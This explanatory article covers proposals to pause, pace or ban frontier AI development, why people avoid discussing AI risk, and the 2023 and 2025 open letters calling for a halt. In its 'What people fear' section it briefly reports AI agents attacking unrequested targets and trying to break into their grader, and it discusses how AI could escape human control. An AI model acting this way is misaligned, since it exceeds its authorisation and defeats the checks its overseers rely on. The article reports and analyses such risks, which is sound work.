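# Calls to halt AI development, the reluctance to discuss AI risk, and what the public supports

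## What a pause, a ban and a shutdown of AI development mean

Calls to halt AI development are proposals to stop building the most capable general-purpose AI models, either temporarily or permanently. These models, and the work of building stronger ones, are usually called frontier AI. A few companies do most of that work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators believe that these companies are building systems people will not be able to control, and that only a halt would be safe. Others, many of whom share this worry, think that a halt would not last, or that campaigning for one delays practical work on safety.

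Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of American adults in September 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Stopping development is an obvious response to a danger of that size, but proposing it had long been almost taboo inside the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pausing or slowing "made little sense" when campaigners raised it in 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked in November 2026 for limits on how intelligent AI may become, but added that this was not a natural position for him, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Remarks by two executives are weak evidence about a whole industry, though these two run leading developers. Both now want some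 kind of restraint, but neither wants development to stop.

Some of the confusion about calls to halt AI development comes from headlines that use "pause", "ban", "slowdown" and "shutdown" almost interchangeably for proposals that would interrupt very different parts of the work.

### How a company makes a frontier model

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A training program sets the weights, rather than engineers setting them by hand. It starts them at random values and adjusts them a little at a time to improve the outputs.

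The longest and most expensive stage is pretraining, which gives the model its basic abilities, as UA.News explains in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). For weeks or months, the developer runs a huge amount of text and other data through the model on a cluster, meaning thousands of specialised chips wired together in a data centre. The model predicts the next fragment of text, and the program measures the error and adjusts the weights to make the same error less likely.

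A freshly pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. The developer then trains it further by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and strengthening whatever led to good scores. Much of a model's skill as an agent, a system that carries out long jobs on a computer by itself, comes from this stage.

After that the developer tests the model, uses it in-house and releases it, either as a service on the company's own computers or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. A company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* attributes the recent acceleration of research at Anthropic to unreleased models. A rule that covered only public releases would not apply to such models.

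### What people fear

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. It is hard because training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, and a model can score well in ways its developers never wanted. According to Amodei, for example, a swarm of OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded them.

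Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or switch off an AI system. Most people think of misalignment as the cause, but there may be others. According to NDTV Profit, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it became intelligent enough.

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar covers AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or that could threaten humanity. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* uses the word for a self-improving AI far beyond the best human minds in virtually every domain. A company could build AI that the bill covers years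 before it built AI that fits the Common Dreams definition.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces stronger AI. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), counts any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI, and by that definition it has begun. The Indian Express uses a much stricter definition, applying the term only to an AI that designs and builds its successor with no human involvement. The choice of definition matters legally because Amodei wants a speed limit on the fully automated version while companies go on using AI as a research aid.

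This process explains most of the urgency in late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI's own contribution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check that conclusion. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project say they now think that 2027 will probably bring AI that a company would prefer to its whole human research staff, if nobody deliberately slows the work. The writer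 Ramez Naam disagrees in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter pieces of real work than such forecasts imply.

### Pause, moratorium, ban, shutdown and pacing

A **pause** is a temporary stop to training or developing models above some level, which ends on a set date or when developers meet a condition. In a small example from November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, while smaller-scale internal research continued, according to UA.News. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wants a much larger pause that lasts until alignment and security are in a far better state, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. A pause with a set end date may end before anything has become safer. If a pause instead depends on a condition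 that nobody can meet, it is permanent in practice.

A **moratorium** is a pause imposed by law or international agreement. TechRadar reports that the Sanders–Casar bill includes one, which would require companies developing advanced AI to suspend that work until a new federal department had set safety requirements. This would interrupt both pretraining and further training at those companies.

A **ban** is a legal prohibition with no planned end, and its usual target is superintelligence. The Sanders bill also contains a ban, which Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes as a permanent prohibition, with a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Legislators in Britain have a bill with a similar aim, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026),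 in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act now rather than wait for another warning shot. A ban on superintelligence alone leaves existing models on sale and allows new training that stops short of superintelligence. Some legislators therefore ask for both a pause and a ban. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and, as a further step, to ban superintelligence, Common Dreams reports.

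A **shutdown** is an indefinite worldwide stop to frontier AI development, including closing or controlling the computers used for it. It applies at the earliest stage of development, because developers need a computing cluster to pretrain a model or train it further. It has to be worldwide because one large cluster outside the agreement would be enough to restart development.

**Pacing** means deliberately slowing development without stopping it. Amodei says explicitly that it does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, in Diario TI, summarises the legislation he outlined in November based on this idea. A company with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except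 for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block a training run, an internal use or a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

| | How long it lasts | Whom it binds | What ends it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Through the period of fast progress | Frontier companies, by their own promise or by law | Each delay ends when the waiting period runs out or safeguards catch up | Embedded outside evaluators; under a law, a government agency |
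| Pause | Weeks to years | Whoever agrees to it, sometimes a single company | A date or a safety condition | Often only the company itself |
| Moratorium | Months to years | Every developer under the law or treaty | Expiry, or a regulator's decision | Governments |
| Ban | No planned end | Every developer under the law, for the forbidden systems only | Repeal | Regulators and courts |
| Shutdown | Indefinite | Every developer in the world | Nothing fixed in advance | Governments acting together, through control of chips and data centres |

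Pacing and pausing overlap more than the table suggests. Amodei would let an agency block the training of a model that passes a capability threshold without a matching gain in safety. A company blocked in this way is in a pause, even if the law uses another term. The two policies differ mostly in their default. Pacing lets work continue unless somebody shows a problem or a waiting period applies, while a conditional pause keeps work stopped until somebody shows that it is safe to resume. When the evidence is poor, as it often is with new models, the default determines whether work goes ahead.

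Altman and Brockman's proposal is hard to classify as either pacing or a ban. They want a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The Sanders–Casar ceiling is permanent, but Altman and Brockman would raise theirs as confidence in safety measures grows.

Each of these rules needs a measurable limit, preferably one that an inspector can apply before a training run ends. A compute threshold is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, such as 10^25. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second reach that total in about 29 days. An inspector can calculate the total in advance from the size of the cluster and the length of the run, but it is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. Amodei prefers capability thresholds but, as Diario TI notes, gives no values for them. OpenAI favours perplexity, used together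 with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, an evaluator averages −ln p over all the fragments of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each fragment that actually came next, and raises e to that average. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely fragments, so a lower figure is better. Such measures are closer to what people worry about, but a regulator can take them only once the model at least partly exists.

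Enforcement is a weak point even for the mildest proposal. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have not fully delivered, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about halting AI usually contain three claims: that AI is dangerous, that development should slow, and that only a complete stop is safe. Each is stronger than the one before it, and a person can accept the first and reject the last.

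To support slowing AI development because AI is dangerous, a person must also believe that the extra time would be useful. In 2023, Amodei already thought AI risky but objected to slowing because he could not see what anyone would do with the time. Models were then too weak to act as agents or to deceive in any significant way, and he writes that studying alignment on them was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now calls current models a gold mine of insight and thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This reasoning is coherent, but it uncomfortably implies that slowing down becomes worthwhile only once models are capable enough to do harm. A person can also accept the danger and still oppose slowing because a rival would move ahead. President Trump says he opposes slowing because he fears China would gain an advantage, according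 to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

To justify a complete stop rather than a slowdown, one must also show that even careful development would not be safe enough, or that nobody could tell in time whether it was. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts the danger and the need to slow, but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

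Mowshowitz replies that the point about authoritarian states appears to concern a pause by America or by Anthropic alone. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that bound all the relevant parties. The request is fair because the objection is much weaker if everyone has to stop, though whether such an agreement is achievable is a separate question. The benefits of AI count against a long stop far more than against a short one. Amodei's argument therefore depends mostly on his belief that developers can build AI safely. That belief, if true, makes a complete stop unnecessary, but if it is wrong, developing AI before an authoritarian state does is no protection. Mowshowitz finds no explanation for the belief in the essay.

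Many of the people whom the press describes as wanting to stop AI want something less than a shutdown. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours asks, at a minimum, for a slower race while models are around human level, so that companies have time to test them and check their work. Casar thinks slowing down is not enough and wants to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control", as Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), but this ban would cover only one class of system. Sanders, his partner on the bill, acknowledges that AI has value in scientific research and healthcare. Much of the public also seems to hold a mixed view. Most respondents in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop it completely.

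## Why people avoid talking about the danger of AI

In a Quinnipiac poll, nearly three in four American adults said they worry about AI threatening human survival. Yet campaigns built on that fear had produced little sustained public action by late 2025, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to communicate AI risk. One possible reason is that people are reluctant to talk about the subject. If so, their reasons must be quite different. A voter who brings up extinction at dinner risks an awkward silence, a member of Congress risks looking foolish in the press, and a researcher at an AI company may be risking a career. The evidence on this reluctance is weakest for ordinary people.

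### What surveys show about the public

Pollsters often ask what people think of AI but seldom ask whether they talk about it. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a nationally representative web survey of 2,519 American adults, which a University of Wisconsin–Madison team ran from 7 to 16 October 2025. The team presents the results as an overview of the public's willingness to engage with the science of AI, and stresses the importance of knowing whether people feel they influence its development. The tables cover perceived risks and benefits, research funding, moral objections and knowledge of chatbots' mistakes, but they don't show how often people discuss AI or its dangers.

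In the Wisconsin survey, 48.6 percent of respondents placed AI's risk to society in the top two levels of a five-point scale, but only 24.1 percent placed the risk to themselves that high. Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to see a high risk to society, at 48.7 and 47.0 percent, so fear of starting a political argument seems a weak reason for avoiding the topic there.

In the survey, 46.6 percent of respondents agreed that they had heard people say AI can "hallucinate", or make things up. This is the closest the survey comes to measuring conversation, though it concerns a much milder problem. Talk about AI's faults evidently reaches many people, but some may have heard it on television rather than from a friend.

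AI is not an obscure subject either. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that 48 percent had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26 percent in December 2022. Pew shortened the question in 2026, so the two figures are not fully comparable, but the share had already reached 47 percent under the old wording in June 2025. Pew's published questions do not cover conversations about AI. There seem to be no figures on how often people talk about extinction by AI, so any claim that the public is reluctant to discuss it is an inference from other evidence.

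There is more evidence on whether people feel they have any influence over AI. Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans about their control over AI in their own lives, and 61 percent wanted more. A nationally representative British survey is more relevant because it asked about AI's development. Respondents felt they had no control over it, and they blamed the power of companies or governments, or thought that technology takes its own course. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes that result in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022).

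### Why a worried person might say nothing

One mundane explanation is low salience, meaning that the issue matters less to people than others do. When Pew Research Center asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29 percent of respondents named chatbots, 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction and 4 percent offered a negative view of AI. Asking for a type of AI encourages people to name products, so these figures probably understate how many think of danger. Still, people who think of AI as a tool for writing emails have no particular reason to bring up human extinction.

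*From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests that people rarely dwell on their worry about AI because they avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find nothing in their own lives to connect the danger to. The Wisconsin gap between perceived risk to society and perceived risk to oneself fits the last reason, though people show a similar gap for many hazards.

People may plausibly avoid the subject for fear of ridicule, because extinction by machine is the plot of several well-known films and anyone who mentions it first has to show that they are not talking about a film. Grace's experience is evidence against this explanation for the public. She could not remember ever having trouble discussing AI risk with strangers. A make-up artist in a shop gave her a long rant about the dangers of advanced AI, and a driver in Santiago agreed with her enthusiastically. These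 are a few friendly encounters, though, and people may talk more freely to strangers than to colleagues.

A sense of futility is a better-supported explanation. In Pew's February survey, 67 percent of respondents had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in August 2024, and 59 percent had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly. People who expect neither to act may feel that talking about the danger would be unpleasant and change nothing. But distrust does not always keep people quiet, since they often complain about governments they distrust.

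Lack of expertise might also hold people back. Most people have a view, since only 16 percent told Pew they were unsure whether AI was advancing too quickly, but defending that view to someone who asks follow-up questions is harder. Eom and colleagues found that respondents wanted 57 percent of future public debate on AI policy to focus on science and 42 percent on the public's values, which may mean that many think the discussion belongs mainly to people who know the science.

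Most people have little to lose professionally or financially by talking about the danger of AI, but people whose salary, shares or friendships depend on an AI company may have a great deal to lose.

### How silence can feed on itself

Even a weak reason for keeping quiet can have a large effect if people take their cue from one another. In the 1970s, the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described one such process, which she called the spiral of silence. People fear isolation, so they watch which opinions seem to be gaining or losing ground. Those who think their opinion is losing ground say less about it, which makes it look rarer than it is and makes others who hold it more careful too. Eventually, a common view can sound eccentric. Later tests have mostly found the effect to be real but small. Noelle-Neumann expected it on morally charged questions, where people can lose friends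 for giving the wrong answer, and it is not obvious that AI risk is such a question for most people.

In pluralistic ignorance, the members of a group privately agree, but each believes he is nearly alone and acts accordingly. When nobody understands a lecture, for example, each student may take the others' silence as a sign that they understand it, so nobody asks a question. To show that this is happening, a researcher has to measure both what people believe and what they think others believe. Climate researchers have done such work, and *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) cites a study of biased beliefs about other people's attitudes to carbon taxes. Many polls measure what people believe about AI, but the Wisconsin and Pew tables have no data on what people think others believe, so pluralistic ignorance about AI risk remains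 a guess.

In 1978, the American sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model that shows how little it can take to keep a crowd silent. Suppose 100 people in a hall all think that AI could kill everyone. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must speak up before he will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 speaks regardless, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to speak. Two people have now spoken, so the person with threshold 2 does too, and this continues until all 100 have spoken.

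If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still speaks, but the other 99 stay silent even though they agree, because each of them needs to hear at least two people speak first. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A journalist in the hall would report an alarmed public in the first case and one eccentric in the second, although the two audiences are almost identical.

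More generally, let F(n) be the number of people whose threshold is n or lower. Once n people have spoken, F(n) are willing to speak, and the process stops at the first n for which F(n) = n. With the original crowd, F(n) = n + 1 for every n up to 99, so everyone speaks. After the swap, F(1) = 1, so the process stops after one person. If the gap is at a higher threshold, more people speak before the process stops. For example, if someone with threshold 41 replaces the person with threshold 40, 40 people speak.

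In the same model, one more speaker can end the silence. If a visitor walks into the silent hall and repeats the warning, two people have now spoken, so both people with threshold 2 join in, and eventually everyone else does too. This is the best argument that one outspoken person can matter. But the model assumes that everyone hears everyone else and that all 100 people care about the subject. If 60 of them find it boring, a visitor won't get those 60 to talk.

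### The AI field before 2023

Grace's essay of December 2022 describes a silence about slowing AI down within the AI safety community, many of whose members thought that AI might kill everyone. They had spent about fifteen years working on how to make a superhuman AI safe, and they treated the difficulty of the problem as a reason to work harder. When somebody proposed slowing down instead, she writes, the usual answer was "of course not", and people then avoided thinking about it further.

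The reasons she collected were that slowing down would mostly hold back the United States and its more careful companies, that worldwide coordination looked hopeless, and that campaigning for a slowdown would betray friends at the AI companies, whose goodwill the safety community wanted to keep. One alignment researcher she quotes feared that AI researchers would come to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". She also suspected less respectable motives, such as discomfort with open conflict and the hope of living long enough to enjoy what advanced AI might bring. For some people, the phrase "slow down AI" brought to mind sabotage or terrorism, so they quickly dropped the idea.

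Grace agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo", but added that the taboo itself needed explaining. Her discussion of norms about acceptable speech, elsewhere in the essay, offers part of an explanation. People may enforce such a norm because they fear being punished if they don't, so it can survive with very few sincere believers, as a form of pluralistic ignorance. She does not claim to have shown that this happened here, and she warns that she had only one person's view of a large community.

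A journalist at Vox gave a similar account from outside that community. In 2023, the journalist recalled publishing a long case for slowing AI five months earlier, when the idea was "practically taboo" within the tech industry. Neither account is a survey, but both are consistent with Amodei's later admission that slowing had made little sense to him in 2023. His admission also suggests that some people said little about the proposal because they thought it was useless, not because it was taboo.

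Many AI researchers may also have been worrying about something other than extinction. Ananya Karanam of University College London writes that her team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", and that their answers were very different from the extinction warnings in the news. But a researcher can take extinction seriously and still name fraud or surveillance when asked for a single worry. In a survey Grace cites, the median machine-learning researcher gave extinction a 5 to 10 percent chance.

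### Politicians, in public and at dinner

On 30 March 2023, the day after an open letter called for a six-month pause, a reporter at the White House briefing asked whether the administration would regulate AI. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, pointed to a blueprint the administration had published the previous October. The reporter then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, who had said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The transcript at The American Presidency Project records laughter. He continued, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre said there was a comprehensive process in place, later added that the administration was taking the matter very seriously, and ended by thanking him for the drama.

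The reporter had set the question up as a joke, and Jean-Pierre was laughing at least partly at his delivery, so one should not read too much into the exchange. But he also asked a serious question, whether the warning was crazy, and she never answered it. The laughter made it easy not to answer, and any official watching could see how people would react to the subject.

Some officials were apparently more worried about AI than they sounded. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a 2025 MIRI essay, MIRI's president Nate Soares describes a dinner with an unnamed elected official. Soares had encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought, but the boldest remark any of them made was that future AI might help Iran work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and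 that this could begin within three years. If Soares's account is accurate, the experts had been holding back a view that the official already shared.

Soares concludes that people who fear extinction should say so plainly. He argues that listeners pick up on shame and treat a concern as fringe when the speaker does. His main evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. Most elected officials declined to comment. Several members of Congress praised the book in private, but at the time of writing none of them would endorse it in public.

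That difference between private and public praise is the most direct sign available of political reluctance, but it comes from Soares, who was promoting his book and cannot name the people involved. He says he was told that officials may say what they think their supporters want to hear, and they could do the same at a dinner with worried experts. A legislator may also share the book's fear without wanting to defend everything in it.

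Soares's advice has had one rough test, and he admits the result was ambiguous. When friends of his were drafting SB 1047, a California bill that he says more or less required annual safety reports from AI companies, he urged them to be far more explicit about extinction. They did not do so, and the governor vetoed the bill. One drafter concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought instead that politicians had taken it for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. After seeing the endorsements for the book, the drafter partly agreed with him, but pointed out that speaking plainly might have worked in 2025 when it would have failed in 2023. That caution about timing seems right to me, and it fits Granovetter's model, which predicts that the same words have more effect when others have already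 spoken.

### What changed in 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had done pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and explained why in posts on X that drew more than 125 million views. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*, he added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear privately.

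Jacob Coxon's case shows how money can affect who speaks about the danger of AI. Anthropic employees must stay six months before they own their shares outright, and Coxon left after four, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity*. Because he gave up the shares, nobody could easily accuse him of talking up Anthropic's power to raise its value. Most of his former colleagues don't have that protection. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he feared what the race would push companies to do later.

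Coxon claimed that insiders believe AI could kill everyone and that they tone this down in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed the first claim, also in a public post. He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports. His openness fits poorly with the second claim, because he wrote this as a serving senior employee, though speaking openly may be easier for someone whose job is to worry about safety. Outsiders cannot check what other executives say in private.

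The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) calls Coxon's message the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from within the industry, and AI company employees had already published a joint letter in July. Some replies to him were unfriendly. One, quoted in The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’*, accused him of using the attention to offer "zero solutions", although he had suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Even so, speaking out had become less risky. The heads of both companies he had worked for have since publicly asked for restraint, and Sanders and Casar have cited the threat to humanity in a bill. The Hugging Face attack in July, one of the events Coxon called "warning shots", had also given people a concrete example of the danger, so it is hard to say how much of this change he caused.

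### Reluctant, or only uninterested?

Ordinary people may simply have been uninterested, and none of this shows that they were holding back. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports message tests with 1,063 people in which warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Talker Research (2026), a commercial pollster, found that 54 percent of 2,000 American adults were getting tired of hearing about AI. The strangers Grace describes also fit this view, since they were happy to discuss the danger once somebody else had brought it up.

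In the message tests, a weak response to a warning about extinction could come from avoiding the thought of death or from finding the subject dull. People may also be tired of seeing AI in every advertisement and search result without being tired of hearing that it is dangerous. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that 36 percent of the public think people make AI a smaller deal than they should, and the same share think the level is about right. The first group probably does not want to hear less about AI.

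Lack of interest still seems to explain most of the public's silence better than fear does, since it requires fewer assumptions and there is no direct evidence that people are afraid to raise the subject. The case for reluctance is stronger for politicians and AI company staff because some of them have described it, though these accounts are few and come from people with causes to promote. A pollster could test the public by asking the same people how dangerous they think AI is, how many of their friends they think agree, and when they last mentioned it to anyone. If worried people wrongly believed they were alone, that would suggest pluralistic ignorance. If they judged their friends' views correctly and still never raised the subject, the explanation would probably be lack of interest.

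## Two open letters, for a six-month pause in 2023 and a prohibition in 2025

An open letter lets people who worry about AI see how many others will say so in public. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to steer technology away from extreme risks, has organised two open letters calling for a halt: one in March 2023 for a pause of at least six months, and one in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence.

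### What the 2023 letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its strongest model, in the same month as the letter. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Other AI research and the sale of existing models could continue.

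The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers, and the heads of several nonprofits. More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed it when Fortune (2023) reported on it on 29 March. The total reached 27,565 by 5 May and later passed 30,000. Some early names were false because the letter leaked before the institute was ready and somebody maliciously added people who had not signed.

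Prominent signatories included the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind did not sign. Nate Soares of MIRI signed, but his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky refused because he thought the letter asked for too little.

The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. During the same period, developers would help governments set up regulators, track powerful systems and large computing clusters, mark AI-generated content, settle who is liable for harm, and fund safety research. In April the institute turned most of this into seven recommendations to policymakers, which Stein-Perlman (2023) lists in *FLI report*.

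### The argument for a pause

The letter begins by saying that AI systems were becoming competitive with people at general tasks, and that the leading laboratories had acknowledged such systems could be dangerous. It argues that this called for careful planning, but that the laboratories were instead in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control.

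The signatories warned that the race might end with machines doing every job, or with people losing control of civilisation. They held that decisions about whether to take such risks "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They said developers should build powerful systems only with good reason to think the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. OpenAI had written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the signatories said that point had come.

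Few people disputed that the companies were racing. The claim about control is also a sound reason for caution, since developers cannot show that the next model is safe if they cannot predict what it will do. But the same ignorance makes it hard to justify stopping at GPT-4 or to say how long the pause should last.

The point about unelected leaders supports the fallback, a government moratorium, much better than it supports the main demand, a voluntary pause. Under a voluntary pause, company heads would still have decided when to stop and restart.

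### Whether six months could have been enough

Within days of the letter, the Future of Life Institute's staff conceded in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the government measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but they hoped that a pause would help create the political will for them.

Governments took up AI safety with unusual speed in 2023, yet President Biden signed his executive order on AI only in October, seven months after the letter. Britain held the first global AI safety summit in November. The European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act in March 2024, but the EU had begun drafting it before the letter appeared. A pause might have hurried governments by giving them a deadline, or it might have made action seem less urgent.

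The protocols were a more realistic goal. A handful of companies could probably have agreed in six months on which tests to run before training and releasing a model. But they could hardly have met the letter's standard that any system following the protocols be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", because nobody knew how to show that for a large model. Amodei's view that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment also counts against the pause, though the signatories could reply that almost no one had yet studied GPT-4.

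The institute's best precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Biologists voluntarily stopped some of these experiments, met at Asilomar about seven months later, and agreed on rules for resuming them, so a short pause can produce rules. But most of those biologists were academics without products to sell, and they had a clearer idea than AI developers do of which experiments were dangerous.

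When asked whether other countries would catch up during the pause, the institute answered that six months was too short for that. But it also admitted that six months was too short to finish the work, and a pause long enough to finish it would have given rivals time to catch up.

The real delay might also have been shorter than six months, because the letter did not ask companies to stop buying chips or designing their next models. Suppose a company was about to start a training run that would take six months. If it doubled the size of its cluster during the pause, the run would then take three months, and the model would be ready in month nine instead of month six, a delay of only three months.

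### What happened instead

No laboratory paused in response. By May, the Future of Life Institute (2023) had complained that there was "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". Musk later founded his own AI company, xAI (Dawn, *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*).

Fortune (2023) collected some of the objections in June. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google to warn about AI, thought a pause made no sense because the research would happen in China instead. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the difficulty "sort of a collective action problem". Each company might prefer that all of them stop, but a company that stops alone falls behind and makes nobody much safer. The institute similarly believed that the laboratories would like a pause but felt pressure to keep going, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve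 that pressure.

However, a letter could not provide that commitment. The letter called for a verifiable pause without saying who would verify it, and a company that ignored the call lost only some goodwill. Other critics complained that the letter distracted from harms AI was already causing.

### Whether the letter made worry respectable

Max Tegmark, the institute's president and a professor at MIT, said six months after the letter that he had never expected an immediate pause (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). He said his main aim was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, since many were anxious but feared "being branded Luddite scaremongers".

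The letter mentions no such aim, so a sceptic might think Tegmark adopted it only after the call for a pause had failed. But Pichai had guessed within days that the organisers probably meant the letter to start a conversation, and Musk did not think anyone would agree to pause either, Fortune reports. The sceptic could still object that companies can more easily treat a request as a gesture when the people making it do not expect it to be met.

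Other signatories gave their verdicts in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had signed to make experts' growing fears known and called the public response "mindblowing". Bengio saw a "groundswell of alarm" and praised governments for their openness. The psychologist Gary Marcus was much less satisfied, complaining of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" and pointing out that no new laws had passed.

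Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, marked the open letter's first anniversary in *The Pause Letter* (2024). He welcomed the executive order, the British summit and the AI Act, but wrote that the companies had, if anything, sped up and that the technology had advanced faster than regulation.

These people had all signed the letter and had reason to think well of it. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), a more independent source, also concluded that the letter had helped to normalise expressing deep fears about AI. But ChatGPT had come out only four months before the letter, and GPT-4 in the same month, so public alarm would probably have grown anyway. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) write in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that expert warnings triggered the political action of late 2023. Their evidence is that the action came after the warnings. Two of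 the seven authors, including Aguirre, belong to the institute.

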